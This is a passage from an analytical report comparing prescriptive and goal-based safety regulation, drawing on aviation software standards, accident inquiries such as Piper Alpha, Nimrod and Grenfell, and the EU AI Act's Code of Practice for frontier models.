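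Heimdahl and colleagues also reviewed three standards from outside civil aviation, covering general software development, NASA projects and medical devices. They found nothing that could replace DO-178B and no evidence that the industry needed to radically change how it used the standard. But all three standards set out processes for developers to follow, so the team did not compare DO-178B with a goal-based standard such as the British defence one. They considered assurance cases separately, as one of many methods.

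When the poll asked what else respondents would include in software assurance, the most common suggestion, from 27 per cent, was to ensure good requirements. Only 14 per cent wanted more testing. These engineers wanted help with the problem identified in the wheel-brake study, that evidence of correctness is of limited use if the requirements are wrong. A new prescriptive objective could provide that help, as could greater freedom.

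Automation could also cause a loss like the one Airbus noticed when it ran fewer tests. Heimdahl and colleagues warned that skilled engineers doing a job by hand may notice faults they were not asked to look for, and that nobody knows how much safety depends on this.

### Why contractors could not make their case

British defence contractors had the freedom that DO-178B's critics wanted, but some used it badly. Penny and colleagues traced the problem to a habit of documenting the effort put into developing a system well, whereas a goal-based standard requires evidence of how the finished system behaves. A contractor could have years of meeting minutes, reviews and signed procedures and still be unable to show that an alarm would sound in time.

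The safety specialists contractors hired might not know the sector's hazards or how the company had built the product. Those hired late had to defend design choices they could have improved earlier. A designer who consults a safety engineer early might choose a simpler component because its behaviour is easier to prove.

Some evidence was also impossible to recover afterwards. Suppose a contractor has a list of 12 faults in an off-the-shelf component but never recorded how long customers had been using it. The list can't support any claim about the failure rate without the operating time, because 12 faults in 10 million hours might support a claim of reliability, while 12 in 1,000 hours would refute it.

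Penny and colleagues thought a company might need several years to adapt. They proposed training, worked examples, software for drawing arguments, and reusable justifications for common components such as operating systems. They admitted that good examples would be hard to find, because most real safety cases are commercially confidential.

Templates and reusable arguments help novices by leaving them fewer choices, but if most contractors adopt the same template, the goal-based standard begins to work like a prescriptive one. A reused argument can also be wrong in its new setting. For example, an argument that an operating system responds quickly enough may hold for a display but not for a brake.

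Practitioners outside British defence report similar obstacles. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is based on interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who found assurance cases useful for explaining safety arguments and managing safety issues among people from different disciplines. Their main difficulties were poor tools, weak integration with the rest of the development process and a shortage of experienced people. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but two of the three match what Penny and colleagues had reported 17 years earlier, which suggests that those two do not go away with time alone.

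### Where good practice gets lost

Researchers at York have tried to find out why accepted good practice fails to reach working engineers. Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding safety engineering practice*, argue that companies and standards committees have spent decades fixing safety practice without first establishing what was wrong with it. They distinguish three versions of practice:

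- *as desired*, which is what a project's leaders or a standards committee believe would achieve the best safety outcome;
- *as required*, which is what the written standards and company procedures tell people to do;
- *as observed*, which is what people actually do.

Osborne and colleagues use checklists as an example of a fix that can address the wrong gap. Suppose a company wants its engineers to think hard about how software could cause an accident, but its procedure only requires them to complete a hazard form, which they copy from the last project. A manager who notices the copying might introduce a checklist to make sure everyone fills in the form properly. The engineers would then follow the procedure more faithfully, but it would still not require the analysis the company wanted.

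Even when a standard allows alternatives, a company's own procedures may forbid them, or the procedures may allow them but engineers may never propose any. FAS's question from industry is an example of the first problem, in which companies could make optional activities compulsory. In either case, more permissive wording in the standard would not help unless people in the company also changed how they worked.

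Osborne and colleagues worked through an example from military software. In a doctoral thesis, *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice*, Osborne (2024) developed the method further and concluded that an organisation can use it effectively to find what prevents it from following best practice. The thesis's criteria for good practice include identifying the specific ways software could contribute to each hazard, the analysis missing from the DO-178C evidence for the wheel brakes. The method assesses one organisation at a time, so assessing the whole defence industry would require many contractors to use it and share their results.

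Osborne and colleagues also question whether written standards should be the measure of good practice. They point out that the objectives and techniques in IEC 61508 come from committee members' experience and judgement, not from an evaluation of data. They leave open whether a design is safe because its developers followed a standard or because they cared enough to make it safe. The standard is itself expert opinion on this question, with some of the same weaknesses as a poll, although the committee members had to debate their opinions over several years.

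### Rules and principles among safety professionals

In *Guided by principles or rules* (2025), Pilbeam, Denyer and Sutliff asked 29 experienced British safety professionals about the choice between rules and principles. The participants came from fields including aviation, construction, energy, healthcare and rail. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer repeated surveys and can reconsider their answers after seeing or discussing the group's results. It had three workshops and three rounds of surveys over about two months.

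The participants first described accidents they knew about and their causes, then suggested 671 practices that had helped prevent those causes. The researchers grouped these into 18 practices and noticed that participants had described each one both as a rule, meaning a specific procedure, and as a principle, meaning a broader aim. For example, the rule about responsibility was to draw up charts showing who is responsible for what, and the principle was to foster a culture of shared responsibility.

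In the first survey, 21 people rated both versions of each practice for importance, from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important), and for difficulty, from 1 (very easy to implement) to 5 (very hard). The averages below cover four of the 18 practices.

| Practice | Importance as a rule | Importance as a principle | Difficulty as a rule | Difficulty as a principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from incidents | 4.38 | 4.71 | 1.95 | 3.65 |
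| Responsibility | 3.57 | 4.33 | 2.20 | 3.45 |
| Communication | 3.71 | 4.62 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Risk-based decisions | 4.19 | 3.67 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Average of all 18 | 3.98 | 4.18 | 2.64 | 3.31 |

Participants rated the principle as harder to implement for 16 of the 18 practices, and four of those differences were statistically significant. They rated it as more important in 12 cases, but none of those differences was significant. The researchers used a strict threshold because they made many comparisons. Their test also treated the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, which may have hidden some real differences.

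Pilbeam and colleagues concluded that the professionals saw principles as harder to implement but more effective, especially in complex situations. The survey asked about importance and difficulty, not effectiveness, so the ratings support the claim about difficulty much better than the claim about effectiveness. When participants explained their choices in the final workshop, they stressed that hazards change and that people need to adapt, which is a reasonable argument for principles but doesn't measure how well they work.

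The paired descriptions also differ in more than flexibility. A company can set up a process for investigating incidents in a few weeks, while persuading people to treat failures as opportunities to learn may take years. The second aim is more ambitious, so it would be harder under any kind of regulation. All 18 practices concern organisational management, and even the rules are much looser than an order to install a one-metre rail. The study is therefore better evidence of how safety managers think than of whether engineers should be free to choose their verification methods.

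Participants said several principles were difficult because people feared losing control, which may be the study's most useful finding for regulators. In the third survey, 12 of 25 respondents still ranked encouraging people to take informed risks among the five hardest practices. A manager who fears blame for a bad decision has good reason to prefer a written rule, even if the regulator would accept a better alternative.

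### What regulators have seen

*Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018) reviews experience with both approaches for the British government. The work was finished in 2015 and draws on published research and discussions with the regulators of workplace safety, solicitors and food. Systematic evidence was limited, so the review mostly collects experience and does not measure results.

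Regulators who had adopted goal-based rules reported some innovation in how firms complied, which in some cases helped best practice keep up with technology. Some firms seemed to welcome the responsibility these rules gave them. These reports support the claim that freedom leads people to try new methods, but a new method might be safer, cheaper or both, and a regulator without data on harm may find it hard to tell which.

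Smaller firms had more trouble. Some did too little, others did more than the law required, and a compliance industry of outside consultants often grew up around them. A small firm that cannot tell how much is enough may guess low to save money or guess high to avoid prosecution. Consultants can reduce this uncertainty, but they have a commercial reason to recommend more work, and a firm that buys finished documents may learn little about its own hazards. These firms were paying someone else to take the responsibility for safety that the Robens committee had wanted firms to take themselves.

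Some firms also wrongly thought the move to goals meant that the regulator would enforce the law less strictly. Others complained that goals left too little accountability. Decker notes that some commentators suspect policymakers in fields such as financial services like goals because they shift the blame for failures to the firms. Regulators who chose a goal-based regime have a stake in its reputation, so their reports of problems deserve more weight than their reports of success.

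Rules also failed in some fields, where they had multiplied until they were expensive to follow, confusing and inconsistently enforced, as in the American nursing homes. Regulators still relied mainly on rules where a hazard was obvious or severe, where bad practice needed to change quickly, or where a simple rule was the most efficient answer. Experience led them to roughly the approach that the economic models recommend.

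### The price of combining both

Most of these sources recommend a mixture. Hawkins and colleagues saw a role for a safety argument even when a developer follows a prescriptive standard. Pilbeam and colleagues thought rules and principles should complement each other, since rules make principles practical and principles discourage people from exploiting gaps in the rules. Decker found that pure versions of either approach were rare in practice.

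In British nuclear regulation, licensees must produce safety cases under conditions that set high-level goals. But Guerra and Sheridan point out that where a system's reliability depends significantly on software, the regulator's assessment principles also call for compliance with appropriate standards. For such systems, the licensee therefore needs both a safety argument and a record of having followed accepted practice.

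Mixtures of prescription and flexibility differ in how they handle conflicts between the two. Suppose a developer has a convincing argument that some software is safe but has not met one of the standard's objectives. Under DO-178C, the developer must still meet the objective unless the certifier accepts an alternative. Under SW01, conformity to a standard was only one source of evidence, so the argument could be accepted anyway. If a mixture does not settle this in advance, each assessor has to decide, which brings back the inconsistency that American companies complained about in 1998.

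The larger cost comes from paying for both compliance and a full safety argument. In the earlier made-up example, a published rule with alternatives cost £2.5 million for 100 projects. If the regulator also required every project to spend £50,000 on a safety argument, the total would rise to £7 million, even if that argument also served as the project's case for any alternative. The extra £4.5 million would be worth paying if the arguments exposed one hazard that would have destroyed an airliner, but if they only restated the compliance records, it would be better spent on testing. The assessor would also need more time and a wider range of skills.

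Standards that mix prescription and flexibility can also become more prescriptive over time. Pilbeam and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholar Julia Black and colleagues that principles encourage regulators and firms to write guidance notes, which can turn into required practice. A small firm has a strong reason to follow the guidance exactly, because departing from it means hiring someone to defend the departure. As a result, mainly large companies can afford to use the flexibility.

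A regulator could limit these drawbacks by asking for arguments only where they are useful. For the wheel brakes, the developer could meet DO-178C's objectives as usual and write a short argument about how the software might contribute to a hazard, plus an argument for any objective it met by an unusual method. Nobody has tested this mixture against a full safety case or against DO-178C alone, but separate teams could try each approach on the same software with planted hazards.

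## What accident inquiries show

Accident inquiries examine serious failures, which practitioners seldom see. Their members can usually demand documents and question the people involved, so they can establish what a developer claimed, who checked the claim and what the checker missed. Inquiries have followed disasters under both detailed rules and broad goals, so we can ask whether the two kinds of regime fail in different ways.

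### Piper Alpha

In the 1980s, British oil platforms worked under rigid rules that applied equally to every installation and that inspectors enforced, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). On 6 July 1988, workers on Occidental Petroleum's Piper Alpha platform removed a safety valve from one of two pumps for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. When the other pump failed that night, the night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the first pump. Flammable liquid leaked past the plate and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people.

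Occidental had a procedure that should have prevented this. Before a maintenance job, staff filled in a permit to work, a form that tells everyone else which equipment is out of use. A permit for the missing valve existed, but the night shift never learned of it. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that the permit system had also failed in an earlier accident, for which a court had fined the company after a government investigation (Hansard, 1990). Occidental had still not corrected the weakness that the investigation had found.

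Lord Cullen's inquiry blamed poor communication and weak management. Senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and government inspectors had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. The platform's layout supports Cullen's view that rules about separate pieces of equipment deal badly with interactions between them. Its internal walls could hold back a fire but not an explosion, and the first blast disabled the control room. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms then fed the fire with gas.

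Replacing rules with goals would not necessarily have helped. A report written for Occidental in 1986 had warned that a gas fire from the pipelines could quickly destroy the platform's structure, but managers did not act because they thought such a fire too unlikely. The same managers might have reached the same conclusion in a safety case.

The old regime may also have been short of inspectors. Frank Dobson, the opposition's energy spokesman, told Parliament that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations, or about 27 each, and that Cullen had found their work "superficial to the point of being of little use". Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, and that Cullen had objected to the kind of inspection they did. The two men were probably counting different staff in different years. If Dobson was right about the shortage, we can learn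 little from Piper Alpha about how well the same rules would have worked with enough inspectors.

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. Each operator now had to submit a safety case covering its management system, its control of major hazards, a temporary refuge for the crew and a means of escape. The operator also had to audit its own management, and the regulator had to check those audits. Cullen was particularly critical of official guidance. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reports that he thought people interpreted it in ways that discouraged alternatives.

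The new regulations took effect in May 1993. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, operators submitted well over 200 safety cases, and the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had two years to assess them all. That is roughly two a week, and neither side had much experience with this kind of document. HSE (2020) reviewed a later version of the regulations and recommended keeping them, but this is weak evidence that they work because HSE runs the regime.

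### Deepwater Horizon

American offshore rules were more prescriptive than Britain's had become, but they left some important choices open. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico so that another rig could later produce oil from it. The weight of drilling mud in the well had been holding back oil and gas. Before replacing much of that mud with lighter seawater, the crew had to check whether the cement at the bottom of the well could hold back the oil and gas by itself.

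In 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig checked the cement in a well with a negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches for anything flowing in. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, while a smaller pipe connected to the same well showed none. The crew accepted an explanation for the difference that experts later rejected, and treated the test as a pass. The cement had failed, and gas reached the rig and exploded, killing eleven people.

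The regulations did not require this test or define what counted as a pass. A detailed rulebook can therefore leave people as much freedom as a goal-based standard does when they face a decision its writers did not foresee. The crew also had no stated goal to show they had met, and nobody outside the project had to agree with their reading of the result.

BP had also obtained permission to depart from a rule that required a cement plug no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. The regulations let officials approve alternatives case by case, and an official took less than 90 minutes to approve BP's request to put the plug about 3,300 feet down. At that depth, the crew would remove more of the heavy mud before the plug was in place, which put a greater load on the cement at the bottom of the well. This is the kind of mistake whose probability is *b* in the earlier inequality, an assessor accepting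 an unsound proposal, and it happened under a regime that most people would call prescriptive.

President Obama's national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster blamed management failures at BP and its contractors Transocean and Halliburton. It also found that the regulator lacked the money and expertise to oversee deepwater drilling, and had the awkward second job of collecting revenue from the companies it regulated. The commission recommended stricter technical requirements and a risk-based approach similar to the North Sea's.

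The US government issued both prescriptive and flexible rules in October 2010. One made the negative pressure test compulsory and required an independent engineer to certify parts of the well's design. Another required operators to run a safety and environmental management system. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, note that the European Union responded with a directive on offshore safety. The United States therefore added management duties to its existing rules, while Europe, which already had more flexible regimes, extended its legislation after an accident outside its jurisdiction.

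### The sensor that came back

In August 2005, a Boeing 777 suffered an upset near Perth but later landed normally. Hawkins and colleagues, who compared two ways of assuring an aircraft's brakes, used Johnson and Holloway's 2007 analysis of the incident to show what compliant testing can miss. The aircraft's motion-sensing unit had six accelerometers so that it could keep working if one failed. One failed in 2001, and the software stopped using its readings. The aircraft flew for four more years with the faulty sensor still in the unit.

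When a second accelerometer failed, the software resumed using false readings from the one that had failed first. The aircraft pitched up, its airspeed fell from 270 knots to 158, and the crew received a stall warning. Australian investigators found that certification testing had not revealed the fault. The developers had tested the software against its requirements, as specified in DO-178B, but not for this sequence of failures. The FAA ordered airlines to install an earlier version of the software.

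A rule requiring developers to test every sequence of two sensor failures could have covered this one. With six sensors, there are only 6 × 5 = 30 such sequences, so a developer could test them all. But this rule is easy to write now because we know that the problem was the order of two failures. Before the incident, someone would have had to choose it from many possible rules about power cuts, timing, temperature and other conditions.

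A safety case would have left the developer free to look for such sequences, and its hazard analysis might have covered what happens to a sensor after the software rejects it. But an analyst could equally have assumed that the software would go on ignoring the sensor. The incident supports Hawkins and colleagues' point that a system can pass every required test and still be unsafe, but it does not show that developers with more freedom would have found the fault.

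### Nimrod

The best-documented failure of a safety case is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe in the lower fuselage. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

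Engineers created the dangerous arrangement long before the safety case, fitting the hot pipe in about 1969, extending the system around 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment around 1989. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, which gave the Ministry of Defence a reason to re-examine the design. The ministry paid the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to do the first two phases. The ministry's own Nimrod team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

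BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the Nimrod review's executive summary, which is reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These included H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe. At the handover meetings, the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not mention how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

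On paper, three organisations had examined the same case. If each independently had a one in ten chance of missing a serious error, all three would miss it only one time in a thousand. But if the second and third rely on the first, the chance is still one in ten. Haddon-Cave found that the ministry and QinetiQ did rely on BAE in this way, and that everyone assumed the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years.

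Goal-based standards made this failure easier in one respect, because a safety case lets its author choose what to argue. The people who wrote the Nimrod case set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of asking how it might not be. Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety" in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He described military safety cases in general as long, obscure and often written by consultants who had never seen the equipment. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. None of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrods had helped write the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew it existed.

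Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses told him that railway companies relied on outsiders to write their safety cases and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". The companies had therefore met the duty to write a safety case without doing much of the thinking Cullen had wanted from operators after Piper Alpha.

The Nimrod's design was already more than 30 years old when work on its safety case began, so the safety case did not create the danger. Without the new requirement, perhaps nobody would have looked for fire hazards at all. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. The accident is therefore evidence against accepting arguments that nobody has read, and only indirectly against requiring safety arguments.

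Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", because their purpose was to manage risk, not assume safety. He wanted the services to write them in-house, keep them short and give front-line crews and maintainers a major part in the work. He also recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness, which the ministry set up in 2010. However, the ministry's main safety standard for contractors still uses the name "safety case".

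### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced detailed building bylaws with a performance-based law in 1991, and a national code followed in 1992. The code required walls to keep out water that could damage the building, and the main structure to last at least 50 years. A builder could follow a published "acceptable solution" or propose an alternative, which a local council or a private certifier would judge. This closely resembles the rule with alternatives that was cheapest in the earlier example.

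Builders in the 1990s put up many houses with smooth, plaster-like walls and little or no roof overhang. Rain got in around windows and joints, and many of the walls had no drainage gap behind the cladding, so trapped water rotted the timber frame. By one estimate that Decker cites, this affected about 42,000 homes and cost 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars, or about $269,000 per home.

Too much freedom is often blamed for this, and it was part of the cause. Builders used cladding systems that had no long record in New Zealand's climate, and officials accepted them with little evidence of how they would perform. But a published standard made the damage worse by allowing builders to frame walls in untreated pine, which rots quickly when wet. The national timber standard permitted this from the mid-1990s, and the government's building authority adopted it in its acceptable solution in 1998,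 so builders who used untreated frames were following the rules.

The two decisions also depended on each other. Untreated timber is reasonable if the wall stays dry, and a small leak does less harm if the timber resists rot. Whoever approved the timber seems to have relied on the cladding, but whoever approved the cladding had no duty to ask about the timber. People judged compliance one part at a time, so this goal-based code had the weakness that Cullen saw in prescriptive rules.

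An official review led by Don Hunn reported in 2002 that the failure extended across the whole building industry, from design and construction to inspection. New Zealand's Building Act 2004 kept the performance-based code but introduced licensing for builders and audits of the councils that approve plans. The acceptable solution for external walls, a published way of meeting the code, also became far more detailed. It required designers to score each wall for its risk of leaking and to include a drained gap behind the cladding of walls with higher scores. Builders went back to treated timber.

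### Grenfell Tower

Building law in England also set a goal. Under Requirement B4(1), external walls had to "adequately resist" the spread of fire, given the height, use and position of the building. Official guidance, called Approved Document B, described ways of meeting the requirement, but designers could use other methods. In 2016, builders finished covering Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, in combustible insulation and aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire reached the outside wall and spread up the tower, killing 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the walls did not comply with B4(1).

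The goal would have ruled out the cladding, but the guidance was much less clear. For the surface of a tall building, it accepted Class 0, a grade that mainly describes how the face of a material, rather than what lies behind it, behaves in a fire. A panel with a thin metal face could earn this grade despite its plastic core. The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024 and quoted by SpecFinish, found the guidance "poorly worded and liable to mislead designers". Designers thought following it guaranteed compliance with the law.

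Cullen complained in 1990 that official guidance discouraged alternatives. At Grenfell, people were in principle free to think for themselves, but the official guidance gave them a reason not to. Errors in the guidance could also cause harm at every other site where someone relied on it.

Manufacturers made the problem worse by withholding safety information. Arconic, which made the panels, had test results showing that they performed far worse when bent into box-shaped cassettes, the form used at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. The inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed the extent of the danger. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to the wall it used for a test, then sold the product without mentioning them. A certificate from the British Board of Agrément, a private certification body, gave buyers a misleadingly favourable account of the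 panels. Engineers need reliable evidence to choose a means of compliance, and much of the evidence available here was misleading.

Nobody on the project made up for this. The fire consultants wrote that the refurbishment would not worsen the spread of fire outside the building, and promised to confirm this in a later report that they never produced. The architect, the main contractor and the cladding contractor each believed that someone else was responsible for checking. The council's building control department, whose job was to enforce the law, did not examine the cladding properly and issued a completion certificate. In 2001 the government had commissioned a test in which panels of this type burned violently, but it neither published the result nor tightened the guidance.

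The first major change after the fire was prescriptive. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall, which left no room to argue that a particular combustible material was safe. The Building Safety Act 2022 then added more flexible duties. The people responsible for a tall residential block must now assess its fire and structural risks and keep a safety case report, a version of the document that had failed on the Nimrod. A new regulator must also approve the design before building work begins.

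The final report went further and proposed a single construction regulator answering to one minister, according to Building's *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*. The government accepted the inquiry's findings in February 2025 and agreed to act on all 58 recommendations, nine of them only in principle. The Cabinet Office's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025), last updated in October 2026, tracks them publicly. On 7 December 2026 the government also began an independent review of the whole building safety system, according to the housing ministry (MHCLG) in *Government launches review of building safety system* (2026). The rules written since the fire may therefore change again before anyone knows how well they work.

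Repairs to existing buildings have been slow. By June 2026, owners had finished work on 1,672 (38 per cent) of the 4,411 residential buildings over 11 metres known to have unsafe cladding, according to Loc (2026), in *Nearly half of unsafe cladding buildings await remediation*. The government has since introduced a bill that would create criminal penalties for people who obstruct repairs, according to Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs*. The number of buildings is also a rough measure of how widespread the error was, since thousands of separate projects, with different architects and inspectors, had produced walls that needed fixing.

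No court has yet decided who, if anyone, committed a crime. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) reports that police have sent prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 organisations. The organisations include firms, the housing ministry, which was the regulator, and the council, which owned the tower and was the local enforcer.

### Comparing the six cases

| Case | Who could check the claim? | Who paid the checker? | Was the goal measurable? | Did anyone record the problem or departure? |
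|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | A few government inspectors | The public | Equipment rules, yes; quality of management, hardly | Yes, on a permit the night shift did not see |
| Deepwater Horizon | A regulator short of expertise | The public | The test gave a number, but no rule defined a pass | Yes, BP applied for the deeper plug |
| Boeing 777 | The developers and aviation authorities | The developers and the public | Yes, for the requirements as written | No, nobody had noticed the fault |
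| Nimrod | The ministry's team and QinetiQ | The ministry | Only by judging whether risks were tolerable | Yes, as open hazards in reports that few people read |
| Leaky buildings | Councils and private certifiers | Builders and owners, through fees | Only after years of rain | Often not, since many drawings left out the details that leaked |
| Grenfell Tower | The council's building control department | The applicant, through fees | Only with a large fire test, which nobody ran on this wall | Partly, as a promise of further analysis |

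Safety checks have failed under both private and government inspectors. The Grenfell inquiry criticised certifiers for being too accommodating to manufacturers, which gives some support to the suspicion that checkers are lenient when they depend on the developer for money. But the inspectors of Piper Alpha and the officials who approved BP's plug worked for the government, and in New Zealand both councils and private certifiers passed leaky houses. Public pay removes one reason to overlook faults, but it does not give an inspector more time or knowledge.

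Measurable goals helped less than one might expect. The crew of Deepwater Horizon saw a reading of 1,400 pounds per square inch and explained it away. A measurement protects people only if someone has decided beforehand which values require work to stop. In New Zealand the goal was reasonably clear, but an inspector cannot measure, on the day the builder finishes, whether the work will last 50 years. Both cases support having a fairly specific requirement somewhere in the system, even if the law states a goal.

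In four of the six cases, somebody had written down the fatal weakness or the departure before the disaster, but the document did not stop the work in any of the four. This is where the cases differ most from what either side in the debate would predict. The usual advice to make developers record their alternatives is therefore incomplete. BAE could list H73 as open and still hand over the safety case, because nothing required anyone to close the hazard first. The final summary under DO-178C is a stronger safeguard, because applicants must justify any problem they leave open, but it still depends on the certifier reading it.

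The cases show failures under both prescriptive and goal-based regimes. Prescriptive rules left a gap at Macondo, while faulty published guidance undermined the goals at Grenfell and a faulty standard undermined them in New Zealand. Managers ignored known dangers under both kinds of regime. In nearly every case, a check by someone outside the project was weak. This pattern is less significant than it looks, because an accident happens only when a problem gets past every check, so an inquiry will almost always find a checker who missed something.

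### Why inquiries mislead

Governments hold inquiries into disasters, and very rarely into systems that worked. If a country had four disasters at 2,000 sites with prescriptive rules and two at 200 sites with safety cases, counting inquiries would make the safety cases look better, although their disaster rate was one in 100 sites, compared with one in 500 under the rules. The six cases discussed above can't be used even to compare the number of disasters under each system, because they are famous examples, not a random sample.

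The same problem affects the causes that inquiries identify. Haddon-Cave found his dozen faults in military safety cases generally, yet very few military aircraft have exploded in flight. If 80 per cent of safety cases are badly written, there is an 80 per cent chance of finding a bad one behind any crash, even if bad writing has no effect on safety. Testing for an effect would require comparing the safety cases of aircraft that crashed with those of similar aircraft that did not. Inquiries are better at tracing a mechanism than at estimating how often it operates. The chain from hazard H73 to the fire is convincing, however many other safety cases were poor, because the documents show each step.

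Hindsight also distorts judgment, because people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. It makes the missing rule look obvious too, as a compulsory pressure test did after Macondo and a test of every pair of sensor failures would after the Boeing incident. Nobody lists the hundreds of other rules that would have seemed equally sensible beforehand but would have cost money and prevented nothing.

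Barrell, who ran the new offshore regulator after Piper Alpha, observed that it often takes a major accident to expose the shortcomings of regulation. But an accident exposes only the shortcomings of the regime in force at the time. Decker writes that regimes tend to swing from one approach to the other after a shock, with the old approach blamed for everything and the new one presented as the cure. North Sea regulation swung twice, to detailed rules after the *Sea Gem* sank in 1965 and to goals after Piper Alpha. In the United States, the presidential inquiry into the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island complained that regulation had produced "rule-following automatons". If the operators had ignored their rules and caused the same accident, an inquiry could just as easily have asked for stricter rules.

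Recommendations that go against this tendency deserve more attention. Cullen condemned a prescriptive regime but wanted to keep some of its rules, and New Zealand's reformers kept a performance-based code that had just cost the country billions. Haddon-Cave had stronger reasons than almost anyone to abolish the safety case, but in 2017 he told the nuclear industry that it was "invaluable" if people used it properly.

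## How rules for advanced AI divide prescription from choice

The committee that wrote DO-178C could draw on decades of certified aircraft software. Governments writing rules for advanced AI have no comparable record, because developers are still inventing ways to test and control their systems. Under the usual theory, a regulator in this position should set goals and leave the methods open. Most of the new rules concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

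### Three routes through the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties broadly and offers several ways to show compliance.

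| Route | What the developer does | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | Follows a standard that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request | The law presumes compliance with whatever duties the standard covers |
| Code of practice, for general-purpose models | Signs and follows the 2025 Code | The Commission checks the developer against the Code, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance |
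| Alternative means, for general-purpose models (Article 55 where there is systemic risk) | Makes its own case | The Commission judges whether the means are adequate |

Article 55 requires a developer who uses neither a code nor a standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", but the Act does not define "adequate".

No harmonised standard yet covers frontier models, and those for high-risk systems are late. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025, but the two standards bodies missed the deadline. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission had argued that companies needed the standards before the duties took effect.

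In principle, companies could have met the high-risk duties without any standards. Under Article 40, companies that follow a standard are presumed to comply, but using one is optional. Legislators nevertheless delayed the duties. A law that leaves the method open may therefore still depend on detailed text, because many companies do not want to work out and defend a method by themselves.

### What the Code fixes and what it leaves open

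Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission. Its safety and security chapter appears in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). On 1 August 2025 the Commission published its opinion that the Code meets the Act's requirements, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. A commentary in AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), praised the Code for turning high-level requirements into concrete standards.

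Some of the Code's requirements are nearly as concrete as the one-metre rail. A developer that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach must send an initial report within five days, or within two if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers must encrypt stored models with at least 256-bit security where encryption is appropriate. They must also give evaluation teams enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations.

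The Code is much less specific about how dangerous a model may be. Every developer must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer defines its own tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. It then explains which tiers are acceptable and with what safeguards, adds a safety margin, and may proceed only if its own criteria allow it.

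The Code is most precise about paperwork and computer security, where good practice is fairly settled, and least precise about how much risk is acceptable. It leaves that decision, which is the most important one, to the company that wants to sell the model. This division fits the theory that regulators should prescribe what they understand.

The Code improves on aviation practice in one respect, by requiring developers to record their main safety decisions and why they relied on a particular best practice or a newer method. If every signatory did this well, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) could find out which combination of methods each developer had used, something researchers studying DO-178C have rarely been able to do. But developers need to show these justifications only when the Office asks. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication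 is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Equivalent methods and equivalent models

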